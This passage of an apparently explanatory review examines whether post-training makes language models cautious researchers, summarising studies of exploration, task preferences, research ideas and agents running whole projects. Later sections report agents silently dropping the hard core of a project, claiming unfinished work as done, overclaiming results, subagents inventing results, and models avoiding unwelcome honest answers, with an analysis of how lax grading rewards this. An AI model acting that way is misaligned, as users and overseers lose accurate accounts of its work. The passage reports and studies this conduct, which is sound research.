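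The models mostly seem to have made a different mistake. According to JafariRaviz and colleagues, they tended to enter a branch and follow it to the end regardless of the reward. A model that did this after choosing its first branch at random would score about 0.68, not counting anything it found with its leftover queries. With 48 queries, eight of the ten model versions scored between 0.63 and 0.71, while a simple program scored 0.96. GPT-5 mini with medium reasoning scored only 0.54, low enough to suggest that it did favor branches with early gains. For most of the others, the tendency to stay on a branch explains the result without any preference for safe returns.

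### Fresh starts and summaries

If a model settles too early, starting again should help. JafariRaviz and colleagues estimated the effect of dividing the 48 queries among separate runs and keeping the best result. They proved that this can't help an ideal searcher, since a single run could make all the same queries, but it helped most of the models. The table gives scores on the hill-search task.

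| Model | One run of 48 queries | Two runs of 24 | Three runs of 16 | Four runs of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 nano, medium reasoning | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

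The less a model benefits from a longer run, the more it gains from splitting its queries between two shorter ones. Suppose it finds the high peak 30% of the time with all its queries and 25% of the time with half of them. Two independent half-length runs would then find the peak at least once about 44% of the time.

Based on a single run, more reasoning had mixed effects. It helped GPT-5 nano, but GPT-5 mini scored lower with medium reasoning (0.58) than with minimal reasoning (0.77).

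The researchers also replaced the record of past queries with a summary at regular intervals, testing this only on Qwen2.5-7B. The model's score rose from 0.33 to between 0.43 and 0.62, and was highest with six summaries. Besides shortening the record, the summaries pointed out gaps the model had not explored and prompted it to consider whether it was stuck near a low hill. The improvement could therefore come from this advice, which would show that a model explores more when reminded to.

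### Dull work and difficult work

A model might choose an easy task because it wants to succeed or because the alternative is tedious. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) studied the second possibility in 20 models from ten developers. Each model had to choose between two tasks and then start the one it chose, so the choice had a consequence for the model.

In one experiment, models chose between two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other. Three of the tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words alphabetically, and three were creative, such as writing metaphors. When tedious and creative tasks required the same length of output, models usually chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones. This gap was wider in more capable models. Its correlation with a general index of ability was 0.83 among the nine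 models that always reason before answering, and 0.58 among the nine that didn't reason, though the latter could be due to chance.

This is a dislike of tedium rather than difficulty. Converting the fortieth temperature is no harder than converting the first, and Wang and colleagues measured effort by the number of tokens a model produced. In research, this dislike could even work against conservative planning, because the safest project is often a long series of routine variations on something that already works.

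Caution could also explain the result. Unlike the creative tasks, the tedious ones have right answers, so a longer list gives a model more chances to make a mistake that someone could catch. A model that gets each item right 99% of the time would complete a list of 80 without error 45% of the time, but a list of 160 only 20% of the time. A model that had learned to avoid failing checks would then choose the shorter list even if tedium had no effect on its choice. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

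In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. No test varied difficulty directly, but some of the results bear on it. Models preferred questions that seemed to come from a sophisticated asker and questions where a good answer could help a great deal. Under the usual conversion of scores to probabilities, a model would choose a question with high potential for help over one with low potential about 76% of the time, other features being equal. An agent that cared only about succeeding would not be expected to care how much its answer could help.

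Models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, choosing them only about 14% of the time on the same basis. Wang and colleagues regard this as a hidden form of sycophancy, in which the model avoids the question instead of flattering the user. If the habit carried over to research, a model might avoid projects likely to show that its user is wrong. That would be a kind of caution, but it would have little to do with a project's odds of success.

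The study also gave models free time without a set of options to choose from. When they could write about anything, 84% of their 400 essays had a contemplative tone, and the most common subjects were memory and attention. The models differed more when they had a computer and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical pictures such as the Mandelbrot set, a famous fractal, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. These activities are familiar and undemanding, but each session lasted at most ten turns, which left little room for an ambitious project. The more capable models did more within that limit.

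### Whether training explains the choices

Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives do not easily explain many of these preferences. Developers train models to be helpful assistants, and users would like assistants to do tedious work. Post-training also does not obviously reward a preference for abstract reflection over practical questions, or a dislike of real estate and retail tasks. The preference for technical work is less surprising, since many models were trained extensively with RLVR on coding. Wang and colleagues also suspect that preference training causes the avoidance of unwelcome answers.

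A preference could come from training even if it conflicts with the developer's aims. Preference training might reward something that merely accompanies helpfulness, and a model might pick up a dislike of boring work from pretraining text, which contains many complaints about it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that without base models they can't tell which preferences come from pretraining and which from post-training. Molinaro and colleagues and JafariRaviz and colleagues also report no comparison between a model and its base version, so none of the three studies directly tests whether post-training changed a model's preferences.

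Gemini 2.5 Pro is the main evidence against the simple claim that post-training makes models risk-averse. It was also post-trained, but in the potion game it chose hard goals about as often as people did and learned almost every recipe. If post-training caused GPT-5's preference for easy potions, then either the cause was a part of post-training that differs between developers, or something else in Gemini's training counteracted it.

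Other preferences are widely shared. Rankings of question types had a typical correlation of 0.79 between pairs of the 20 models, which came from ten developers. This agreement could come from pretraining on similar text or from post-training with similar aims. The typical correlation was only 0.53 for choices between professional tasks, and capable models tended to agree more with one another than with weaker ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the stronger models may have been trained differently, or that some preferences appear only as ability grows.

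## Research ideas from models compared with those of scientists

A model that proposes a research idea must come up with the goal itself instead of picking one from a list. Three large studies from 2026 compared models' ideas with those of scientists working on the same subjects, and each found the models' ideas narrower in some way. None tested a base model, so they can't show directly that post-training is the cause, but they report differences between models, subjects and instructions that make some explanations more likely than others.

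### Combining existing papers

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, started from 11,683 published papers, about half from machine learning conferences and half from the science journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, a language model identified about six earlier papers that had probably inspired it. Nine models each read the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and proposed one new idea, with a motivation and a method. One of the nine, GPT-5.4 mini, sorted all the ideas, including its own and the scientists', into seven kinds of motivation and seven kinds of method. Two of the researchers checked its labels on 150 papers and accepted most of them.

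The most common motivation for the models' ideas was that two bodies of work are disconnected and should be connected. It accounted for 12.1% of the scientists' ideas and 47.1% to 64.2% of the models', depending on the model. Merging or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of the scientists' ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models'. When Chen and colleagues reduced each idea to one sentence, the main verb was "integrate" in 34.2% of the ideas from two of the models and 2.35% of the scientists'. The scientists were much more likely to replace one part of an existing method (9.13% against 0.92%).

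Chen and colleagues call integration a safe move, but they measured only what kind of idea each one was, not its chance of success or its value. A project to unify two theories can be very ambitious, and replacing one part of a method can be routine. The human ideas had also passed peer review at selective venues, which may reject many papers that merely combine two methods. The study is good evidence that models' ideas follow a template, but much weaker evidence that the template is cautious.

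Some of the template probably comes from the task. The instructions described the model as a scientist "skilled at synthesizing ideas from existing literature", gave it a handful of papers and asked for a feasible approach. Joining the papers is an obvious response. Chen and colleagues tried more neutral wording, and the share of connecting ideas fell from 49.7% to 44.9% for Qwen3-8B but rose from 52.2% to 54.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The neutral version still supplied the papers and asked for something feasible, so it tested only part of this explanation. The scientists had no such instructions, and the model picked the earlier papers afterwards to fit ideas the scientists already had.

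Letting the same two models reason in writing before they answered made them more repetitive. The share of connecting ideas rose to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B and to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Chen and colleagues call the version without reasoning the "base model", but it is the same post-trained model with reasoning switched off. The result fits the claim that RLVR narrows models, since RLVR mostly trains this kind of reasoning. It could equally mean that any model that reasons for longer settles more firmly on its first plan.

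The field also made a large difference. Qwen3-8B proposed connecting separate bodies of work in 73.8% of its machine learning ideas but only 24.3% of its ideas for the *Nature Communications* papers, while the scientists did so in 14.0% and 10.2%. A general habit from post-training should not vary this much by field, so something about machine learning, such as the way its abstracts describe gaps in earlier work, must also matter.

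### Distance from the starting papers

In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) studied agents that can search the literature and revise their ideas. They paired five systems for generating ideas with five language models and collected 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer to supply chains. Each run began with five related papers. One system used a single prompt, while the other four could look up further papers from the same period and then criticise, rank or rewrite their ideas. Every system was asked for novel ideas, and Agent Laboratory was asked for ideas "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

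Tang and Yang used an embedding model to measure how much texts differ in meaning, on a scale where 0 means no difference. They defined spread as the average distance between ideas in the same research area, and compared it with the spread of human papers in that area. They defined distance from the start as how far an idea lies from the average of its five starting papers, and compared ideas on this measure with later human papers that cited at least one of the five.

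| Source of ideas | Spread | Distance from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 0.599 | 0.410 |
| All AI systems | 0.554 | 0.322 |
| Agent Laboratory | 0.541 | 0.382 |
| Co-Scientist | 0.563 | 0.328 |
| AI Scientist | 0.548 | 0.320 |
| ResearchAgent | 0.570 | 0.313 |
| Single prompt | 0.546 | 0.265 |

The agents' ideas were 7.5% less spread out than the human papers and about a fifth closer to the starting point. The distance measured for the human papers is probably too high, because a paper can cite one of the five starting papers in passing and be about something else.

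The distance varied greatly between systems. Agent Laboratory, which had the most emphatic instructions, closed about four-fifths of the gap between the single prompt and the human papers. Unlike the other systems, it also has several agents discuss each proposal, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. Its ideas moved away from the starting papers but were the most tightly clustered of all, so an agent can follow an instruction to be original and still be predictable.

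Among the five language models, GPT-5.4's ideas were the closest to the starting papers (0.289) and the least spread out (0.518), while those of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, were the furthest from them (0.337). This fits the claim, since newer models tend to have had more reinforcement learning. But the two models also differ in size, pretraining data and developer, and another recent model, Qwen3-35B-A3B, had the widest spread of the five.

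The agents' ideas were less spread out than the human papers in all 12 fields except mathematics. This is slight evidence against RLVR as the cause of the narrowing. Developers use RLVR heavily on mathematics, and Karouzos and colleagues found that it reduced variety most on the kinds of task it rewards, so if RLVR were responsible, the narrowing should be easiest to see in mathematics.

The result closest to the claim is that the agents rarely chose a new problem. Only 10.5% of their ideas contained a research question that was absent from the starting papers, while 90.4% contained a new method. But the five papers had set the topic, and a graduate student with the same papers and instructions might also have kept the question. Ideas in sociology and business had new questions much more often and new methods less often, which Tang and Yang think matches how research in those fields normally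 proceeds. If the models were imitating each field's customs, they could have learned them in pretraining.

The agents' ideas covered 28.5% of the following year's most common keywords in their field, compared with 36.5% for the later human papers. Cautious agents would be expected to follow popular topics, so this shortfall looks more like poor foresight than caution.

### Hypotheses that scientists rated

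Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists to judge models' ideas about the scientists' own work. They collected 121,640 recent preprints, papers posted online before peer review, in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. A model extracted each paper's puzzle and some background facts, leaving out the authors' hypotheses. One puzzle was why people who borrow as a group, and are all liable if one defaults, repay more reliably than people who borrow alone.

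Bao and colleagues then had 26 models propose answers, and sent each paper's authors the five that differed most from one another. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. In each set, a scientist scored a hypothesis for novelty, feasibility, the probability that it is true, and their own willingness to adopt it.

Models without reasoning training proposed much the same hypotheses as one another. Reasoning models differed more from one another, from the other models and from the scientists. If RLVR were the main cause of narrow ideas, the reasoning models should have been more alike in their hypotheses. However, the two groups contain different models from different companies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training. It also doesn't measure the diversity of any single model's outputs.

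This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that reasoning narrows ideas, but Chen and colleagues counted kinds of idea, while Bao and colleagues measured differences in meaning. A model that always proposes combining two topics, but picks a different pair each time, would look narrow by the first measure and varied by the second.

Bao and colleagues also found no sign that models from the same company had more similar ideas than models from different companies. They should have, if the details of a company's post-training shaped its models' ideas. Bao and colleagues suspect that training methods and pretraining data have become much the same across companies. If so, this comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

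Every model, including two agents that could search the web, also proposed null hypotheses less often than scientists, who seldom propose them. These hypotheses predict that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. Bao and colleagues conclude that no model spontaneously proposes null hypotheses, which is a stronger claim than this difference in rates supports. They attribute the difference to pretraining. Scientists tend to publish positive findings and leave failures unpublished, they argue, so the text that models learn from contains few null results. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, the difference could arise without post-training.

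Avoiding null hypotheses is also not obviously cautious, because in a field where most suspected effects do not exist, a prediction of "no effect" would usually be right.

### What scientists reward

The ratings also suggest that a model trained on scientists' preferences could learn to favor probable hypotheses over novel ones. Bao and colleagues estimated how each quality affected a scientist's willingness to adopt a hypothesis, holding the others constant. One extra point for probability raised willingness by 0.31 points, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, rating these as more probable and less novel.

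Bao and colleagues conclude that scientists are risk-averse, but the ratings don't establish this. The scientists rated each hypothesis's chance of success, and nobody rated how much it would be worth if it were true, which is the "worth" column in the three-project example. The scientists had also already written the papers, so many of them knew how the puzzle had turned out, and they may often have rated a hypothesis as improbable because they knew it was wrong.

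Even so, a model trained to propose whatever scientists are most willing to adopt would learn to favour probable ideas over novel ones. This is the clearest route in these studies from preference training to conservative planning. Bao and colleagues trained a reward model on the ratings, starting from Qwen3-14B, but it scores novelty, feasibility and probability separately rather than predicting willingness to adopt. Anyone who uses it to train another model has to decide how to combine the scores.

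That decision can determine whether the same reward model trains a bold planner or a cautious one. Suppose a safe idea scores 3 for novelty, 7 for feasibility and 7 for probability, while a bold idea scores 9, 6 and 3. Adding the scores favors the bold idea, 18 to 17. Weighting them as the scientists implicitly did (0.12, 0.13 and 0.31) favors the safe idea, 3.44 to 2.79.

The training also took account of the gap between a scientist's two ratings, which ordinary preference training ignores. Including it should help ideas that a minority loves. The biology version agreed with scientists on which of two hypotheses was more novel 69% of the time, and on which was more probable 67% of the time. For comparison, Bao and colleagues calculated that two reviewers of the same conference papers agree on which is better about 61% of the time.

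Three leading reward models trained on general preferences picked the hypothesis that scientists considered more probable 51% to 55% of the time, and the more novel one 47% to 51% of the time, little better than chance. These reward models therefore hardly reflected scientists' preference for probable ideas, and a language model trained with them would be unlikely to acquire it. One would expect this if raters mostly compare chatbot replies and seldom research plans. The result is evidence against preference training as a cause of language models' caution in science, although the private reward models of the large companies may be different.

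### First impressions and finished work

Earlier evidence suggested that models were more adventurous than experts. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, a study involving more than 100 natural language processing researchers, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) found that AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and experts' ideas averaged 4.84. The AI ideas also scored higher for excitement. Chen and colleagues cite this study as evidence that models' ideas are often less feasible, but Si and colleagues found no significant difference on the remaining measures, including feasibility.

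These ratings are compatible with the narrowness found in the later studies. The experts in 2024 judged ideas one by one, whereas Chen and colleagues, like Tang and Yang, compared whole collections. Someone who reads a single proposal to connect two subfields may find it original, and would notice the template only after reading many more.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same researchers then tested whether the ideas worked by having 43 experts each carry out a randomly assigned idea, written by either a model or an expert. Reviewers scored the ideas before and after execution. Scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures after execution.

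The AI ideas looked exciting on paper and then disappointed, whereas a conservative planner's ideas should look modest and then work. This pattern is closer to the bluffing that right-or-wrong scoring should teach. The models are now old, and neither study compared them with their base versions, so this can't settle whether post-training taught them to oversell. The results do suggest that a reader's first impression of a proposal is a poor guide to how ambitious or sound it is.

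### Poor judgement as an alternative to caution

Models might also propose unadventurous research because they cannot tell which ambitious ideas are good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement on AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which, after the discussion, one researcher rated one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale and felt strongly confident.

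Leading models picked the researcher's preferred proposal between 41% and 60% of the time. Claude Fable 5 did best, scoring 60% at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at its lowest. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so most of the models did not measurably beat chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time.

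That figure applies to the clearest cases. Before the researchers discussed their scores, and with all levels of confidence included, they agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Since people's research taste also differs, a model that doesn't match one researcher's choice is not always wrong. But the models did badly even on the pairs where people mostly agreed.

One of the models' mistakes may come from post-training. Opus 4.6 had written each proposal in response to a question, and the researchers had instructions not to focus on how well it answered that question. The models were given the same instructions but still gave the question too much weight. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on pairs that answered the same question rose by 17 percentage points, although there were only 18 such pairs. Instruction tuning teaches a model to satisfy the request it is given,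 so this mistake is a plausible side effect, but it doesn't favour safe proposals over risky ones.

Changing the order of the two proposals also shifted the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Bao and colleagues found similar weaknesses when they asked models to rate hypotheses. No model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists', and most fell just above the middle of the scale, which makes it hard to pick out an exceptional idea.

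An agent with poor judgement is not necessarily conservative. One that picked at random among the three projects in the earlier example would earn 1.52 on average, compared with 0.95 for one that always chose the safe project A. But poor judgement can make playing safe the right decision. Suppose an agent can choose project A or one of two long shots, and one long shot is project C, worth 2.0 on average, while the other is worthless. If the agent identifies the good long shot 77% of the time, gambling earns 1.54 on average. At 60% it earns 1.20, and at 41% it earns 0.82, which is less than A. This comparison is only illustrative, because *TASTE* does not measure the ability to recognise a good long shot. An agent that knew it was bad at this would choose A without being risk-averse, and encouraging it to be bolder would make its results worse.

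To distinguish poor judgement from caution, an experimenter needs to know whether a model's preferences are stable. Trehan and Chopra (2026) test this in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*. A model sees a project's goal and results, then chooses between the next step that the project's researchers recommended and a plausible alternative from a similar paper. Trehan and Chopra separate models that consistently prefer something else from models whose choices are unstable, rather than treating the researchers' choice as correct. A cautious model would consistently prefer the more modest direction, while a model without judgement would choose inconsistently.

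## Observations of agents running whole research projects

A test limited to one proposal or one next step ends before the model gets the result of its choice. An agent that runs a whole project must repeatedly decide what to do after an idea fails, and it may grow more cautious as failures accumulate. A few teams have let agents run projects for days or weeks and then read the logs.

### A hundred experiments on one design

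Safdar and Saadeldin asked an agent to improve an image-recognition model that could only compare its channels, the separate features that it computes across the whole image. Most published techniques suit models that compare different parts of an image, so the agent could not rely on familiar methods. It proposed each change, edited the code or settings, submitted the training run, interpreted the result and recorded it in a log. Over about ten weeks it submitted some 150 runs and used about 2,400 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). The paper describes the model behind the agent only as a "frontier instruction-tuned LLM" and gives its name in supplementary files.

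The agent changed one thing per experiment, then committed or discarded the change by the greedy hill-climbing rule explained earlier. This rule can miss changes that work only in combination. Suppose changes X and Y each lower accuracy by 0.2 points alone but raise it by 1 point together. The agent tries and discards each in turn, so it never tests the pair. It will also discard any change that needs several rounds of tuning before it helps. Such changes are probably more common among bold redesigns than small adjustments.

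The rule also accepts very small improvements. Four of the changes the agent committed improved accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, or one more correct image in 10,000. Retraining the same design with a different random seed would probably change the score by more than that.

On the first set of images, the agent raised accuracy from about 70% to 97%, and its first change accounted for four-fifths of the gain. Later it plateaued, and only six of 29 successive ideas helped, by an average of 0.17 points. The team then gave it access to the research literature, and the share of its ideas that changed the model's code, not just its settings, rose from 5% to 76%. Safdar and Saadeldin see this rise as evidence that the workflow had been limiting the agent. But they had also amended its instructions to permit code changes, and that permission alone may explain the rise.

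Their main evidence that the model itself is cautious is that the agent retreated to small steps after a bold idea failed. They report that each retreat lasted several turns and ended only when a person prompted the agent. However, they do not define "bold" or count the retreats, and one case in their log could count as either a retreat or a second bold attempt. A structural change lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, by far the worst result of the project. The next idea in the log was another version of the same addition, based on a different published method, and it worked.

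By this point the agent was working on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, under instructions that required bold structural hypotheses and listed five example directions. Seven structural ideas failed before one worked. That idea, the first of the agent's last ten, used a compression technique from Linformer, a method published in 2020. Two related designs failed, and then the agent applied the technique to the main body of the network, which gave the best result of this phase, 77.91% against 77.65% at the start. Its next five ideas were all variations on this design, and all failed.

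During this stretch the agent repeatedly wrote that it was stuck. In one note it called for a "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but its next proposal was another variation. At the end it did try a structurally different design. That run crashed, and after a one-line fix by the agent the design scored 0.52 points below the best. The team stopped the project there, so nobody knows what the agent would have done next. In this stretch the agent was staying close to a success, which is different from retreating after a failure. Its notes also show that a model's stated willingness to take risks can differ from what it does.

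Safdar and Saadeldin divided the agent's habits between the workflow and the model, rating each contribution by its size.

| Habit | Due to the workflow | Due to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Always builds on the best design so far | Main | Minor |
| Keeps no parallel designs | Main | None |
| Keeps or discards each change by comparison with one design | Main | None |
| Adjusts one setting step by step until it stops helping | Moderate | Minor |
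| Prefers new settings to new structure when both are allowed | Moderate | Moderate |
| Retreats after a bold failure | None | Main |
| Relies on familiar, much-cited papers | None | Main |

The first three habits are restatements of the commit-or-discard rule, so we can't tell from them whether this agent would have been bolder under a different rule. The last habit could easily come from pretraining, since much-cited papers appear more often in the training text.

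The researchers rated a single run themselves and offer their judgement as a hypothesis for others to test. Without a record of human researchers working on the same problem, it is also hard to say whether six useful ideas out of 29 reflects timid planning or is normal for research on a design that was already nearly as good as it would get.

### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis and colleagues imposed no commit-or-discard rule, so their study helps show whether agents become less ambitious without one. Both of their main agents used Claude Opus 4.8, and each had $3,000 to spend on the model plus an allowance for GPUs. One agent had to find out whether developers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and adjust them by editing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other had to design an alarm for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data.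 The alarm should sound when changes in new data make the predictions less accurate, but not when the changes are harmless.

Each agent began with its most ambitious hypothesis, and the papers' original authors found the early hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own first approaches. But both agents dropped their most ambitious targets within the first ten hours, and AI as Normal Technology reports that neither fundamentally changed its approach after that.

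The agents abandoned ideas because of small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. Suppose an idea is correct, but a quick test would show this only 30% of the time. An agent that drops ideas after one failed test will drop this one 70% of the time. If it tests its ideas this way, from most to least ambitious, it will usually end up with something modest. The project then looks conservative even if the agent never preferred safe ideas.

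Kirgis and colleagues had seen this problem in pilot runs, so they barred the agents from starting to write a paper in the first 48 hours unless a subagent (a helper that the main agent launches) judged that they had explored enough. The personality agent planned about 42 hours of exploration across three methods. After five hours it had some basic positive results from the first method, and it ignored the other two. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and committed to its main finding about 40 hours earlier than planned, with 110 hours left before the original deadline.

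The agents also responded to criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats rather than rethinking their data or methods. They could send drafts to a reviewing subagent and to outside AI reviewing services, which raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The subagent never recommended acceptance. One outside service recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". He scored the paper 2 out of 6, and the TabPFN paper scored 1.

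The personality agent spent just over a third of its budget for using the model and the TabPFN agent about 40%, although the team had encouraged them to use it all. A further run suggests that this was not a sign of caution. The team gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in different software, and it spent the full $3,000 in just over two days. It also failed to make a new contribution, partly because it spent most of the money trying out hypotheses and had little left to scale one up. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in a given time because they learned from text by people, who work far more slowly.

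Both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and by the agents' ability to run hundreds of GPU-hours of experiments. Africa thought one result was significant. Earlier work had found that training a model on a narrow kind of harmful answer can make it misbehave in many other ways, and the agent found that training only on the style of such answers did not have this effect. He gave the paper 3 out of 4 for originality. The TabPFN reviewer, Viet Nguyen, credited the agent with an alarm that beat two published methods on artificial changes to the data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the alarm scored 0.76 on those changes but only 0.60 on real ones. Nguyen also praised the paper's honest account of its limitations.

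Some of the agents' later decisions were bold. The personality agent tested a rival method under equal conditions, and the result overturned the agent's main claim. When the team gave it an extra day, it ran a nine-hour experiment with a new method on three processors. The experiment failed, and the agent reported the failure.

The study covered only two questions, so it can't show how common these patterns are. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The software crashed and reset the TabPFN agent fourteen times and the personality agent five times, and each time the agent lost some of its record of earlier work. The team doubts that this mattered much, since the two agents failed in similar ways. Its members disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or became locked into early conclusions.

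### Cautious work and confident reports

If these agents were generally cautious, their descriptions of their work should also be cautious. Those of the two Opus 4.8 agents were, but other agents have avoided the hard part of a project and then claimed success.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to take a machine learning idea to a finished paper with little human help. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did the planning and evaluation, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the code. Three attempts failed. The fourth produced one of the 48 papers accepted from 254 submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference for research with AI systems as lead authors. That paper reported a negative result, showing why a plausible way of detecting jailbreaks does not work.

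One failed attempt was a plan to combine decision-making software that learns to simulate an unpredictable environment with software that searches through a tree of possible futures. An expert consulted beforehand had warned that this would be hard to build. When the training program completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour, the coding agent replaced the tree search, which was central to the idea, with a standard method. It said the new version preserved the project's core idea and was much more efficient. A second agent, assigned to check the output, noticed that the project's name no longer fitted. Trehan and Chopra call this "implementation drift" and saw it in all three failed attempts.

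The agents also reported success despite clear failures, and when drafting papers they called the work the first of its kind or a seminal contribution, whatever the results. This happened partly because the evaluating agent read the coding agent's summaries instead of the raw results. Trehan and Chopra suspect that RLHF also contributed, because it rewards models for being agreeable, but they did not test this. They made only four attempts, each with a single idea, and did not measure how often any failure occurred.

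*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a similar complaint about newer models. It records the experience of Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher there, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long and difficult tasks. He found that the models often left large tasks unfinished but reported them as done. They tended to skip the parts that were harder or that they were more likely to get wrong, especially where a program could not easily check the result. When he gave Opus 4.5 a small research project that involved reproducing a published paper, it often left out substantial parts without mentioning it. If he asked directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it usually admitted that it had not.

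Greenblatt thinks that reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to grade taught the models to do this. Suppose a grader gives half a point for a success and deducts 1 point for a visible failure or an omission it notices. A model that expects to succeed 60% of the time on the hard part of a task loses 0.1 points on average by attempting it (0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4). If the grader notices omissions 5% of the time, skipping that part loses only 0.05 points on average. Training would then favour skipping the hard part and not drawing attention to the gap. If the grader noticed half the time, skipping would lose 0.5 points on average, so attempting the work would be better.

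On this account, post-training leads models to avoid hard work even if they don't dislike risk. They learn to look successful, so they make modest choices when failure would show and write confident reports when nobody can check them. This fits with the incentive to bluff that right-or-wrong scoring creates. Experimenters could test the account by making the checks stricter, which should reduce both the skipped work and the exaggeration if the account is right.

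Greenblatt's evidence is his own experience, and he acknowledges that his guesses about causes are speculative. He also uses the models on the kinds of task where he expects such behaviour to be most common. Kirgis and colleagues searched their agents' logs for similar behaviour and found no significant cheating. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case. Opus 4.8 could be more honest than its predecessors, or the result could be due to the instruction to check.

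Even the TabPFN agent, which was candid about its limitations, overclaimed when it failed to find a useful signal inside the model and concluded that none existed. Nguyen called this "a huge leap". Greenblatt also describes models declaring difficult tasks impossible without good reason. Such claims are bold, but they excuse a cautious choice by giving the agent a reason to stop looking.

Agents can be cautious in what they attempt and still exaggerate their results. The agents that Trehan and Chopra studied simplified their projects and exaggerated the results, whereas Safdar and Saadeldin's agent made small changes and kept honest records. A single trait of caution would not produce both patterns.

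### Workflow, skill and realistic odds

The results of Kirgis and colleagues limit how much of the narrowing the workflow can explain. Their agents had no rule that forced them to build on the best result so far. They could have started again with a subagent that had no knowledge of the failed approaches, but they rarely did. The second run on the TabPFN question used different software and ended with similar faults. However, nearly all the instructions were the same in both runs, and the workflow still pushed the agents towards a modest result. They had to hand in a paper within six days and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. A negative result is the one finding that an agent can nearly always produce, and some of the team's collaborators thought that settling on one so early was close to reward hacking. Experiments that change only the instructions measure this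 influence better.

Lack of skill is a good explanation for the drift that Trehan and Chopra saw. Their agents simplified a project when they could not make the original version run, and a more capable programmer might not have needed to. It explains less about Opus 4.8, which handled all the engineering but lacked judgement about which data to use, when a test was strong enough to reject an idea, and which criticisms mattered most. Memory was also a problem. The agents acknowledged the exploration rules early on but later ignored them, which Kirgis and colleagues attribute to projects too long for a model to keep in view. An agent may look cautious because it has forgotten an instruction to explore.

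The agents may also have been right about their chances of success. Nguyen wrote that, in his experience, the signals the TabPFN agent tried do not work, so the agent was correct to drop them even though it drew the wrong conclusion. In Safdar and Saadeldin's project, small changes may have been the better choice. Their published log covers 52 ideas from the two phases after the agent gained access to the literature and before it moved to ImageNet. Of the 36 that changed the code, 12 succeeded, and those 12 added 0.16 points on average. Of the 16 that changed only settings, 6 succeeded, and those 6 added 0.27 points on average. Counting failures as zero, the average gain per attempt was about 0.05 points for code changes and 0.10 for settings changes, so an agent trying only to maximize accuracy would have had reason to prefer settings changes.

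That comparison has weaknesses. A code change is not always bold, and the project's biggest gain came from a change in settings. Two of the larger gains from settings came from undoing earlier choices that no longer suited a harder set of images. The agent might have gained more from code changes if it had been allowed to develop them over several rounds.

Realistic odds don't easily explain why an agent would retreat for several turns after one failure. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that bold ideas work 30% of the time on its problem or only 5% of the time, so it expects a bold idea to work 17.5% of the time. That estimate should fall to about 15.6% after one failure and about 9.5% after five. If a bold idea was clearly worth trying before the first failure, it would usually still be worth trying afterwards. Agents also overestimate their chances. In Trehan and Chopra's failed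 tree-search project, the planning agents recommended the approach as feasible within six hours on one GPU, when it was far too demanding. An agent that overrates its plans and then abandons them at the first obstacle is not judging its odds consistently or realistically.

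## Experiments that try to change the behaviour

A model's caution is only a default if one sentence in a prompt removes it, and closer to a fixed disposition if it persists through instructions, examples and further training. The difference matters to anyone who runs research agents, because users can correct a default themselves but only a developer can easily retrain a model.

### Bold and cautious instructions

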